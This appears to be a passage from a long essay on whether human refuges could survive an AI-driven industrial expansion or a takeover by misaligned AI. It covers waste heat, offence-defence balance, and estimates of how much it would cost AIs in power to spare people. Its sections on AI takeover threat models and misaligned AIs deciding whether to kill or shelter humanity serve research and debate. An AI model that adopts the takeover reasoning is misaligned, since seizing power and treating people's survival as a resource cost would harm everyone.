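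T = (240 ÷ 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

If industry released another 240 watts per square metre, the planet would have to radiate 480, and its radiating temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), to 303 kelvin.

The surface is warmer than this, averaging 288 kelvin, because the atmosphere traps heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a simple formula for how much industrial heat would warm it. With Q as the heat in watts per square metre, it becomes

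ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/240)^(1/4) − 1]

| Industrial heat | Compared with today | Warming before feedbacks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 W/m² | Same | 0.01 °C | Negligible |
| 20 W/m² | 500 times | 6 °C | Ecosystems could collapse worldwide |
| 43 W/m² | 1,100 times | 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people |
| 240 W/m² | 6,000 times | 54 °C | An average of 69 °C |

These temperatures are too low because the formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. For 1.2 watts per square metre in heavily industrialised regions, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while climate simulations that Balbi and Lingam cite give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

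At higher levels the formula no longer works. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) explains that an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, however hot the ground becomes. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of 280 to 310 for a planet of Earth's mass, and counts the planet's internal heat towards the limit along with sunlight. Industrial heat would count too. Earth already absorbs 240, so industry could add only 40 to 70 before the planet gained heat faster than it could lose it and the oceans began to evaporate. The 303-kelvin planet therefore could not exist while Earth still had its oceans. The limit comes from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column, and real dry regions, which let more heat escape, might raise it somewhat.

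Forty watts per square metre is a thousand times the heat industry releases today, or about ten doublings. Reaching that level would take 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, or ten years if AI-run industry doubled every year.

The source of the energy matters too. Nuclear plants, and stations that beam power down from space, add all their heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the panels add heat equal to at most 30 percent of the power they collect, by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. The figure for Earth is lower, because clouds and air reflect most of this light before it reaches the ground. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would raise the absorbed sunlight to only about 265 watts per square metre. That is below the runaway limit, but the panels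 would leave no farmland and would warm the surface by about 7 °C before feedbacks.

Industrial heat of 240 watts per square metre would take more than a thousand years to evaporate the oceans. A refuge on the deep sea floor might have cold water around it for the first few decades. If the industry stopped early enough, the planet would probably need centuries to cool. It might instead stay hot unless someone shaded it, because a steamy atmosphere absorbs more sunlight.

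High ground would offer only limited protection from extreme warming. In their paper on islands, Turchin and Green suggest that people could survive on the Himalayan plateau, between 4,000 and 6,000 metres, if the world's average temperature rose to about 57 °C. But hot, saturated air cools by only about 3 °C per kilometre of height, so the air at 5,000 metres could still be humid and over 40 °C, conditions that kill people within hours.

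### When industry takes the ground

People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year. At that rate, digging 100 metres off all the world's land would take 400,000 years. If industry grew 6,000 times larger and its digging grew in proportion, it could remove the same layer in about 70 years. A bunker 100 metres down would therefore be safe from ordinary mining but not from an industry of that size.

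Taking the whole planet apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules to lift all of its matter away against its own gravity. The industry in the earlier example, using 240 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, would need 65 million years to supply that much energy. An industry that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would need about 20 years. Earth would therefore be at risk of being dismantled only by an industry that had already spread through much of the solar system and had a use for that much rock.

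Settlers on the Moon or Mars would be little safer if Earth were being dismantled. Dismantling Mars takes about a fiftieth as much energy as dismantling Earth, and the Moon about a two-thousandth, so both might well be taken apart first. A habitat in its own orbit around the Sun would not depend on a planet or moon staying intact, but it would still have to compete with others for sunlight, metal and ice.

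### Where Mars becomes the better place

The astrophysicist Adam Becker thinks people should not plan to escape to Mars. Mora quotes him in *An Astrophysicist Challenges Musk’s Mars Colonization Plans* as saying that "Earth is always going to be a better option no matter what happens". His examples are an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the detonation of every nuclear weapon, and the worst case of climate change. The magazine Distillations and the Weinersmiths make the same comparison between Mars and Earth after a nuclear war.

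Becker is right about his three examples, and even an Earth without oxygen would be a better place for a refuge than Mars. The air outside a sealed habitat would press on its walls about as hard as the air inside, so a small leak would be a nuisance rather than an emergency, and there would be plenty of water to make oxygen from. Even if Earth got half its present sunlight, it would be warmer than Mars.

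"No matter what happens" goes too far, though, because a refuge on Earth might not outlast extreme heat. Turchin and Green, writing about islands, claim more cautiously that shelters on Earth could protect people from most of the disasters they could survive on the Moon or Mars. They list massive, irreversible warming as one of the exceptions.

A reasonable estimate for the crossover is an average surface temperature of about 100 °C. Saturated air at that temperature contains one atmosphere of steam in addition to the ordinary air. The walls of a refuge at normal pressure would then have to withstand as large a pressure difference as on Mars, but pushing inwards instead of outwards. The refuge would also need heat pumps for cooling. Mars would still have drawbacks, mainly radiation and low gravity, but a refuge there could lose heat to its cold surroundings without a pump, and conditions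 would not be getting worse.

The crossover is approximate. A refuge deep in the sea or in rock could stay cool for decades after the surface passed 100 °C, and people inside could raise their air pressure to match the outside, up to a point. But above the crossover, conditions on Earth worsen quickly. At 180 °C, steam pressure would reach 10 atmospheres. *Super-Earths and Earth-like Exoplanets* (2024) puts the pressure from one fully evaporated Earth ocean at about 260 bar, the same as 2.6 kilometres under the sea. The ground beneath that steam would be over 1,000 °C, and no sealed refuge could last there.

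### Refuges for people who expect to come out

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) is the main sceptical review of refuges. Beckstead reasons that a refuge would help only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside live through it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not. He reviews the catastrophes other writers have proposed and finds that most fail the second or third condition.

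Some catastrophes, such as runaway AI and self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere, are "overkill" because they would destroy the refuge as well. Earthquakes and hurricanes are "underkill" because they leave plenty of survivors outside. He expects refuges to be of little use against climate change and nearby supernovae because the damage to the environment would be so lasting. He finds only two cases in which the occupants might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb. He doubts both. After a global food crisis or social collapse, a refuge would add little to the world's remaining people and supplies, though a secret, well-organised group might hold together when others could not.

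He also points out that partial refuges already exist. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, most of which carried over a hundred people and could stay under water for more than 90 days. More than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry and seldom meet outsiders who could infect them.

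Jebari is more hopeful, because he wants protection against disasters that nobody has foreseen. He borrows two principles from engineering. The first is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tonnes, its owners might allow only 50, or even 10. The second is to use several barriers, each strong enough to prevent disaster on its own and different enough from the others that one fault cannot breach them all.

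As his own barrier, Jebari proposes an underground refuge far from cities and military bases, with a reactor, indoor farms and supplies for decades. About 150 people aged 18 to 40 would live there, few enough for everyone to know one another. They would be drafted at random, like a jury, and spend some weeks in quarantine before serving for about a year. The refuge would always be occupied, so people would already be inside when a catastrophe began. In an emergency they might need a majority vote to open the door. They would also keep solar cells, manuals and tools for rebuilding industry on the surface. Jebari estimates that the refuge would cost far less than a Moon colony for 80 people, even at ten times the $2 billion price of a large missile submarine. He puts the cost of the colony at $700 billion plus $150 billion a year.

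In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green propose using nuclear submarines as refuges. The US Navy's Ohio-class submarines each carry 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles with supplies would give each person 5 kilograms a day for five years, about as long as they think a submarine can go without an overhaul in port. The sea would cool the reactor, dilute poisons and hide the submarine, which could move to wherever conditions were best. They think such a refuge could protect people during a temporary rise in surface temperatures to between 50 and 70 °C.

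Another scenario is a computer virus that turns the world's robots against people. A submarine could wait in deep water until the robots ran out of energy and could no longer make parts. Waiting would not work if the robots had a self-sufficient production network, because they would not run out.

### With no surface to return to

All these plans assume that the surface will recover. Turchin and Green say their submarines make sense only if some habitable land survives, and that no refuge will help if the biosphere takes longer than 10 to 50 years to return to normal. Baum and colleagues want refuges so that people can rebuild civilisation afterwards. If the damage is permanent, no refuge on Earth can meet Beckstead's third test, and there is no use in stocking seeds, fishing nets and hunting rifles.

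A refuge would still be worth having, because it would keep its occupants and their children alive even if they never rebuilt anything outside. They might also be the only people left, since permanent damage would rule out the alternatives that Beckstead lists. Uncontacted peoples need living forests, submarines need ports, and Swiss bunkers need a harvest within months. His argument that other survivors would make a refuge unnecessary is strong for a nuclear war, but it is weak if nobody can grow food on the planet. His doubt about lasting damage is harder to answer, because it depends on whether a refuge can run for generations, and nobody has shown that one can.

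The need for different barriers holds up best of Jebari's principles. A bunker, an undersea habitat and a settlement in space would fail for different reasons, so together they offer more protection than three bunkers would. Yearly crew changes would have to stop, and whoever was inside when the doors closed would have to raise the next generation. Cold rock, deep water and usable ore would matter, rather than rich soil nearby.

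Safety factors help much less against damage that keeps growing. Suppose engineers design a refuge's cooling for ten times the industrial heat they expect. If that heat doubles every ten years, the margin lasts about 33 years, but if it doubles every year, the margin lasts just over three. The occupants then need enough industry of their own to keep digging deeper, improve their machines or move the refuge. Otherwise their survival depends on the industrial expansion stopping.

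### Finishing before the damage arrives

A refuge is useful only if people finish, stock and test it while the outside world can still supply parts. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* rates survival plans partly by their chance of being ready in time, which lowers the ratings of the most durable ones. Turchin and Green's 2017 estimates for submarines show why.

| Submarine refuge | People | Endurance | Cost | Earliest date |
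|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines with extra supplies and more women | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine, refitted | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion | 2025 |
| One new, purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 2030 |
| A giant "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20 billion | 2040 |

The price of the ark is very uncertain, and Turchin and Green say elsewhere in the same paper that it could reach $100 billion. The first two dates have passed without anyone starting. Turchin and Green admit that a wholly new design would take 10 to 30 years, during which new technologies could create dangers it was not built for. They conclude that submarine refuges suit a world of slow technological change, the opposite of an AI-driven expansion.

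Fast growth also gives little warning. Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Industrial heat would match that at 70 times today's level, and four more doublings would take it to the runaway limit. If it doubled every year, people who waited for it to match today's greenhouse heating before acting would have four years left, and crops might fail well before then.

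AI-run factories could shorten the building work, and a government could stockpile reactor fuel and spare parts within a few years. Testing is harder to speed up. Wheat still takes about two months to ripen, and the nitrous oxide in Biosphere 2 took up to three years to become dangerous. If builders ran thirty copies of the refuge for five years without trouble, they would have the 150 trouble-free years that a fifty-year refuge needs, but they would still miss any fault that takes longer than five years to appear.

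## Whether a refuge could be defended

Rival AIs, companies or states could destroy a refuge through neglect, pressure or attack, even if it was finished in time and worked well.

Neglect means industry spreads over the refuge because nobody has a reason to stop it. Excavators might remove the rock above it, or factories might warm the groundwater that cools it. Pressure means a rival threatens the refuge to win something from the human-friendly AIs that protect it. The more those AIs would give up to save the people inside, the more useful the threat becomes. An attack means a rival tries to destroy the refuge, perhaps so that people can never regain power.

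Neglect is the easiest threat to prevent, because an industry that doesn't want the site will go around it if doing so is cheap. Protection against pressure and attack depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to withstand an attack of a given cost.

### Keeping up with rivals

Christiano's essay *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) gives a reason to hope that human-friendly AIs could protect people. Whatever an AI with other goals does to gain resources, AIs working for people could do too. If rivals profit from building factories in orbit, for example, the defenders can build them as well. Each side should then keep roughly the share of resources it started with, and people could decide later how to use theirs. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in some board games cannot have a sure way to win, because the first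 player could copy it.

The argument assumes symmetry. Suppose human-friendly AIs hold a tenth of the world's industry and nine equally capable rivals hold a tenth each. None of the ten sides has an advantage over any other, but the nine rivals could combine against the human-friendly AIs. This assumption is therefore more reassuring for a side that starts with most of the resources.

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail, of which human fragility matters most for a refuge. A rival's factories can run in air that would kill people, and its software can restart from a copy. AIs that defend people have to keep them constantly supplied with air, food and cooling, a burden their rivals do not have. Even a small burden compounds if it slows growth. If rival industry grew by 100 percent a year and the defenders' by 95 percent, the defenders' size relative to the rival would fall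 by 22 percent in ten years and 72 percent in fifty.

Moving people into refuges makes this burden much lighter, because the defenders no longer have to restrain everyone else's factories. A refuge for a hundred people needs about a megawatt regardless of the size of the outside economy, so its upkeep takes a smaller share of industrial output as that economy grows.

But a refuge also puts everyone in one small place. A hundred people with 200 cubic metres of air each would fit in a cube 27 metres on a side, and one failure of the air or cooling system endangers all of them at once. On the open surface, an enemy would have to reach billions of scattered people who can breathe without equipment. A refuge is therefore easier to hold hostage than a city, and easier to attack for anyone who knows where it is.

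Christiano also considers storing people and reviving them later. Stored people would need no farm and very little power, and if they were stored as data, the defenders could keep copies in many places. Doctors can freeze and revive embryos, but nobody has revived a frozen adult or run a person's mind on a computer, so for now defenders have to protect living people. Many people would also doubt that a computer copy was the same person.

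### When the defenders stay on Earth

Human-friendly AIs might also lose because the people they work for hold them back. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which defensive AIs answer to companies, police forces, armies or governments. These institutions may lack the mandate or the wish to settle space. If a hostile AI escapes into space and gathers enough resources there, it could build a weapon that no defense on Earth could stop.

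This leads to the post's condition for a "minimum viable defense". If gathering resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defenders must gather enough to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest. A second version applies to science, where the defenders must discover enough to withstand any weapon based on discoveries they have not made.

The condition is hard to meet from Earth because far more energy is available in space. Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An industry that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

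One commenter replies that large structures in space are fragile. Even tiny pieces of debris can wreck a satellite, and a wide, thin structure might collapse after a hit that cost far less than building it, so Earth's defenders might win any early conflict. The post's author mostly agrees but answers that a hostile AI could build too far away to reach easily. Both are probably right at different times, because fragility helps Earth while the structure is small, close and visible. The defenders would therefore have to notice it early and be willing to act.

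*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models collectors around the Sun that supply the power to build more collectors. After four years, the first builder has about 80 times its original collecting area. A rival who started then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The builder might hide the work from rivals by passing it off as asteroid mining or doing it on the far side of the Sun, though the author gives only a 20 percent chance that this would work, and probably not for long.

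Commenters dispute how large the lead would be. One argues that anyone with self-copying factories would start expanding on Earth immediately, because they would lose so much by waiting a year, and that rivals would do the same. Another points out that most of the technology does not exist, and that a crash programme to develop it would be hard to keep secret. These are good reasons to doubt that a company with today's tools could secretly take over the solar system. They are weaker once AI-run industry is already mining asteroids, because the first steps of a takeover would then look like normal business.

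The minimum viable defence is too strict if taken literally. Defenders do not need to match every conceivable weapon if they can detect a dangerous project and stop it. But they cannot do that from inside a sealed refuge, so they need allies outside who control telescopes, spacecraft and industry.

### How much distance helps

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each using the energy of a whole galaxy and separated by 2.5 million light years, the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. An attacker who fires a beam of light aims with information that is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a target that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else. Projectiles can steer towards their targets, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defenders have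 time to see them and push them off course. An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives, which makes it bright and vulnerable.

A careful defender would spread its people over billions of habitats and change the habitats' orbits at random. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to punching holes in fog. A less careful civilisation that kept its industry around stars and planets could lose most of that industry in a surprise attack.

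*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, raises nine objections. Black holes, which Millidge suggests as shields, bend light and can focus it on whatever is behind them. Deflecting a heavy projectile takes far more energy than the word "nudge" suggests. Spreading a civilisation out does not hide it, because it still gives off the same total heat. The critique also calls the result circular, since Millidge assumes from the start that the two sides are equal.

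The critique's most serious objection is that light spreads out over such distances, so the beam needs a far larger source than Millidge allows. This is correct, but the critique overstates how much larger. Its own formula gives a source about 100 million kilometres wide for hitting an area a few hundred kilometres in radius with near-infrared light. That is roughly 100,000 times wider than the 1,000 kilometres the critique attributes to Millidge, but at least 1,000 times narrower than the critique's own figure. Attack is therefore harder than Millidge thought, and the critique agrees that defence probably wins between galaxies.

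Little of this helps a refuge near Earth. Millidge says the defender's advantage shrinks over shorter distances and warns that anything on a predictable orbit is an easy target.

| | Between galaxies | Within the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | 5 million years | At most 45 minutes between Earth and Mars |
| Warning of a slower weapon | Up to about 250,000 years | Perhaps days to years |
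| Number of habitats | Billions | A few at first |
| Strength of the two sides | Equal by assumption | Probably very unequal |

Moving to avoid attack would also take a lot of fuel. A ring-shaped habitat 112 metres across might shift by its own width every 45 minutes, so that it is never quite where an observer on the far side of the solar system expects. With chemical rockets, it would burn more than a tenth of its mass in fuel each year. If the observer were ten times closer, the habitat would need to change its speed a hundred times as much over the year, which is not feasible. These manoeuvres would also avoid only weapons that could not steer.

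Military writers have studied distances closer to those that matter here, and most think the attacker has the advantage. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, summarises the usual argument but disagrees with it. The argument is that satellites follow predictable paths, have no terrain to hide behind and cannot carry much protection without giving up useful equipment. They also age for ten years or more while weapons improve, and a projectile always costs less than its target. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, adds that defenders in space lack advantages they have on land, such as concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies. Kleitz thinks the best defence is an immediate counterattack, but admits that this gives both sides a reason to strike first.

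Townsend answers that armies need the information satellites carry, and that this information can travel by many routes. If one satellite fails, the signal moves to another. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* likewise argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence.

This is a good argument about communications, but it does not apply to people. A network can lose one satellite in a thousand and still work, whereas destroying a habitat kills everyone in it. A single habitat is much more like the expensive, irreplaceable satellites that Townsend admits are vulnerable. Kleitz's argument also fits an orbital habitat better than a settlement on the Moon or Mars, where people can build underground and keep their supplies beside them. An attacker would probably have the advantage against a single habitat in orbit,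 but a buried settlement would be somewhat easier to defend.

### Conflict between settlements

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would make human extinction more likely. *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (Deudney, 2023) starts from a NASA test that changed an asteroid's path. The same technology could protect Earth, support mining or serve as a weapon. Deudney roughly estimates that the asteroids that come near Earth's orbit could release ten million to a hundred million times as much energy as all nuclear weapons.

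People on Earth would have little reason to use asteroids as weapons against each other, since the damage to the climate would kill the attackers too. Deudney worries about independent settlements elsewhere, which could compete for ice and metal and gradually come to see each other as different species. Spreading out would make humanity less vulnerable to a disaster on any one world, but the settlements would have many asteroids to use against each other. AI systems that did not need a living planet would also lack this reason for restraint.

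Drawing on Deudney's work, the philosopher Émile Torres reached a similar conclusion in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlements that distrust each other arm themselves, and each one's defences look to the others like preparations for attack. On Earth, governments can stop this escalation by enforcing the law. Torres thinks no government could do this across many light years, because its orders and police would arrive decades late. Deterrence would also fail, in Torres's view, because humans might by then have evolved into many billions of species, and a victim might never learn which one had attacked. Torres concludes that for settling space, "the longer the delay, the better", a line quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018).

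In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković replies that Torres mixes up very different distances. Messages cross the settled part of the solar system in minutes or hours, so a shared government could work there. Crawford (2022), in a review of Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, similarly points out that news crosses the solar system faster than it crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. Crawford agrees with Deudney that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, and wants settlements to join a federal world government from the start.

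Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. They could also destroy whatever the attackers came for, and the attackers would have billions of undefended stars as easier targets. But he makes an exception for a huge gap in technology, which a few hundred people would face against an industrial expansion. Short distances make a common government possible, but they also make attack easier.

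The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* disputes Deudney's argument that asteroids could be used as weapons. Hitting a planet takes much more precision than missing it, and a suitable asteroid might not come near a given target for centuries. Any sensible programme to protect Earth would track the large ones and notice if someone moved them. Several independent tracking centres would make it hard for a traitor in one to hide the change. An orbital habitat could also move out of the way. The article adds that nuclear weapons are easier to aim and conceal. That weakens the case against asteroid technology, but it doesn't show that settlements would be safe from each other. The article's better argument is that people in fragile habitats have good reason to avoid provoking their neighbours.

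The warning about rivalry seems sound for refuges even if asteroids are poor weapons. A few settlements under shared rules would be safer than many independent ones with their own arsenals. But people who fled an AI-run economy might have no say in those rules and would depend on human-friendly AIs to negotiate for them.

### Hiding, hardening and deterring

A refuge in space would be hard to hide because it has to shed waste heat as infrared light, which any sensitive telescope can pick up. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a shielded ring that houses a hundred people and uses a megawatt of power would radiate about a third more heat than a rock with the same surface area. The difference is this small because sunlight already warms the rock, but an observer who measured both the ring's size and its temperature could notice it. At Saturn's distance, the rock would be at about −180 °C and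 the ring would radiate about thirty times as much heat as the rock, so moving away from the busy part of the solar system would make the refuge stand out more.

Dividing the people among smaller habitats makes each one fainter but leaves the total heat the same. Aiming the heat away from one observer exposes it to another. Millidge argues similarly that, at the scale of whole galaxies, working industry must run hot and so can be seen, while backup equipment can stay cold and hidden. A cold store of seeds, tools or frozen embryos could therefore be concealed far more easily than living people.

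An underground refuge on Earth can hide its heat for longer, because warmth takes centuries to spread through 100 metres of granite. On the sea floor, a decent current would dilute a megawatt of heat until it was barely measurable a short distance away. Construction is harder to hide because it requires a reactor, thousands of machine parts and a great deal of digging, all of which leave records with suppliers. AI systems that can read those records may locate the refuge before it opens.

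Secrecy also leaves a refuge exposed to careless neighbours, because a mining company cannot avoid a site it does not know about. A refuge should publish its location and mark its boundaries if carelessness is the main danger, but keep its location secret if enemies are. Its builders may have to choose before they know which danger they will face.

Hardening means making the refuge strong enough to survive damage. The metres of soil that block radiation also stop small debris, and deep rock protects against accidents on the surface. But no refuge can be fully armoured, because it has to release heat somewhere, and a much richer enemy can keep adding force. Thick walls therefore mostly give the occupants more time, which is useful if someone outside is coming to help.

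Deterrence requires an attacker to expect to lose more than it gains. The people inside a refuge could threaten very little, so they would have to rely on allies with their own industry to deter attacks. The attacker must also have something to lose, and the allies must be able to identify the attacker. These conditions are more plausible with five large powers in the solar system than with the billions of species Torres envisions.

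Townsend writes that attacking a commercial satellite may drag other countries into the war, because many military signals travel through such satellites. A refuge could get similar protection by sharing a power plant or a port with several powerful AI systems, each of which would object to losing it. This might work well, but it would put the refuge in the middle of the industry its occupants wanted to escape.

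| Protection | Against neglect | Against pressure | Against attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Harmful | Good while the secret lasts | Good while the secret lasts |
| Hardening | Good against accidents and debris | Buys time | Buys time |
| Dispersal | Good if sites are far apart | Lowers the stake at each site | Good if they share no weakness |
| Deterrence | Good with clear boundaries | Good with strong allies | Good if the attacker can be identified |

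Pressure is the hardest to defend against, because a rival can make a threat with little effort and never carry it out. The human-friendly AIs could commit to never giving in, which would remove the reward for threatening them. But if a rival doubted that commitment and tested it, people would die. The commitment is more believable when each refuge holds only a small share of the survivors, which is one argument for spreading them out.

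### Many refuges and a shared weakness

Suppose each of N refuges has a chance p of lasting a century, and that their fates are independent. The chance that at least one lasts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each has an even chance, ten refuges together have a 99.9 percent chance of leaving at least one survivor. Now suppose they also share a weakness, such as common control software, with a chance c of destroying them all. The result becomes

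P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

| Number of refuges | No shared weakness | 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 30 | Over 99.9999% | 90% |

If the refuges share a weakness, building twenty more after the first ten barely raises the chance that at least one survives. With ten refuges, cutting the risk of a shared failure from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise that chance from 90 to 99 percent.

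Dispersal improves the odds that somebody survives, but it does not make any particular person safer. Someone in one of ten refuges still has a 50% chance at best. Splitting a fixed number of people among too many refuges would lower that chance by leaving each group too small to support itself. If a self-sufficient group needs about a hundred people, a thousand could fill ten refuges but not fifty.

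The calculation also suits accidents better than attacks, because an enemy that finds one refuge may learn how to find the rest. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, another forum post, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that planets share the risk from hostile AI almost completely, so if it destroys people on one, it will probably destroy them on all. The post argues that an AI transmitted as software needs someone to receive it, so a few of ten settlements might survive by cutting off all contact. A commenter answers that a hostile AI could send machines instead, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Any AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably also destroy habitats elsewhere, which would be far more fragile.

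The commenter's argument is stronger if the AI wants to hunt down every last person. Isolation is more useful against faulty software, disease and AIs that would take over a refuge if it were easy but would not cross the solar system to do it. But a refuge that accepts no messages cannot receive warnings or designs for new parts, and if it accepts no visitors, its people must find partners among themselves.

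Refuges could reduce the danger and still exchange people and spare parts after quarantine. Each could use a different design for its reactor and air supply, and control systems written from scratch by a different team. Crews could also keep simple manual controls for air and cooling that no outside signal can reach. Different designs would mean fewer interchangeable spares, so each refuge would need a larger stock. The human-friendly AIs may be the hardest weakness to remove, because if every refuge relies on copies of the same model, a flaw in its goals would be in all of them.

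## What sheltering people would cost AIs, and whether they would pay

A refuge needs much less defending if the AIs around it leave it alone, and less still if they help to support it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which misaligned AIs, whose aims conflict with what their developers intended, have taken effectively all power. If they had no motive to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry that boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for material. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive might therefore be enough for them to keep people alive.

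Christiano had reached similar figures two years earlier, in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He estimated that sheltering people would use between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources and cause a delay closer to a month than a year.

### The price of a month

Delay would put some galaxies permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, which is consistent with Greenblatt's "well under a billionth". Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars, are within reach, so a month's delay would still forfeit about 17 billion stars.

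Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would cost AIs more than sheltering people's bodies, and that keeping people only as uploads (minds run on computers) would cost the least. The table combines his guesses with Ord's figures.

| What the AIs preserve | Delay | Share of reachable resources | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liveable Earth | Probably under a year | 1 in 5 billion | 200 billion |
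| People in shelters | Probably under a month | 1 in 60 billion | 17 billion |
| People as uploads | About two days | 1 in a trillion | 1 billion |

The figure in the last row may be too low. Greenblatt later said that uploading and sheltering would cause similar delays, because either way the AIs would have to reach everyone before the environment killed them.

Almost all of what the AIs would lose by sheltering people would come from the delay. Giving people a star of their own to live around would lose the AIs one star, while the month's delay would lose them 17 billion. In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that the AIs could keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pausing only while people moved in, and improving the shelters later.

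Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 270 million a day, roughly 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry. AIs with a very large industrial base could perhaps do this, or build the shelters close to where people live. But they could hardly get everyone's agreement in that time, because many people would refuse to leave home or would want more than a few weeks to decide. A voluntary evacuation might take years and burden the AIs as much as preserving the Earth would.

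An AI that cared only slightly about people would have little reason to choose the option that used the most resources. Greenblatt says it might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter.

### When a weak motive fails

Greenblatt names three exceptions. The first is an impatient AI, which values resources much less if they arrive later. An AI that discounted the future by just 1 percent a year would see a month's delay as losing one part in 1,200 of the resources' value, about 50 million times the loss Ord's figure implies. Greenblatt says most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

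Competition is another exception, because if several AIs are racing and cannot agree to slow down together, an AI that spares people could lose a large part of its share. The remaining exception is error. People and organisations rarely get round to tiny goals unrelated to the rest of their work, even when those goals would take little effort, and an AI might likewise never act on its slight concern for people.

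Greenblatt's probabilities are guesses, from notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. He gives an 85 percent chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. After allowing for stronger motives, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. AIs might also kill people to win power, or because they wanted people dead. Including those risks, he expects about half of all people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent.

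An AI's motive for sheltering people could come from its own values or from trade. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also make "acausal" deals, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other wants and act on it. In the comments, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons and a 75 percent chance that trade would give them enough incentive. If those were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84 percent, close to his original guess. The combined chance should be lower, because the trade figure applies only if the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome, and because he agrees that the two motives are correlated. By then he had also raised his estimate that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 percent to 35 percent.

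One reader who accepted the argument's structure still put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The gap between that estimate and 85 percent shows how little anyone knows about whether AIs would care.

### A small share of a huge fortune

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, because being rich makes it easy for him to buy what he wants but isn't in itself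 a reason to fund a stranger's goal.

Trade is not a dependable reason either. Economists since David Ricardo have known a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries make hot dogs and buns. Trading cuts the better producer's work from 26 hours to 25 and the worse one's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes both countries go on existing. If the stronger one could take the other's land and use it better, it might gain more than by trading. Cars replaced horses that could still work because the work was no longer worth the feed.

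A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article argues that an AI that can harvest stars would spare that power only if it cared about people more than about any other use of the same energy, just as most people don't feed the nearest anthill even though they could easily afford to.

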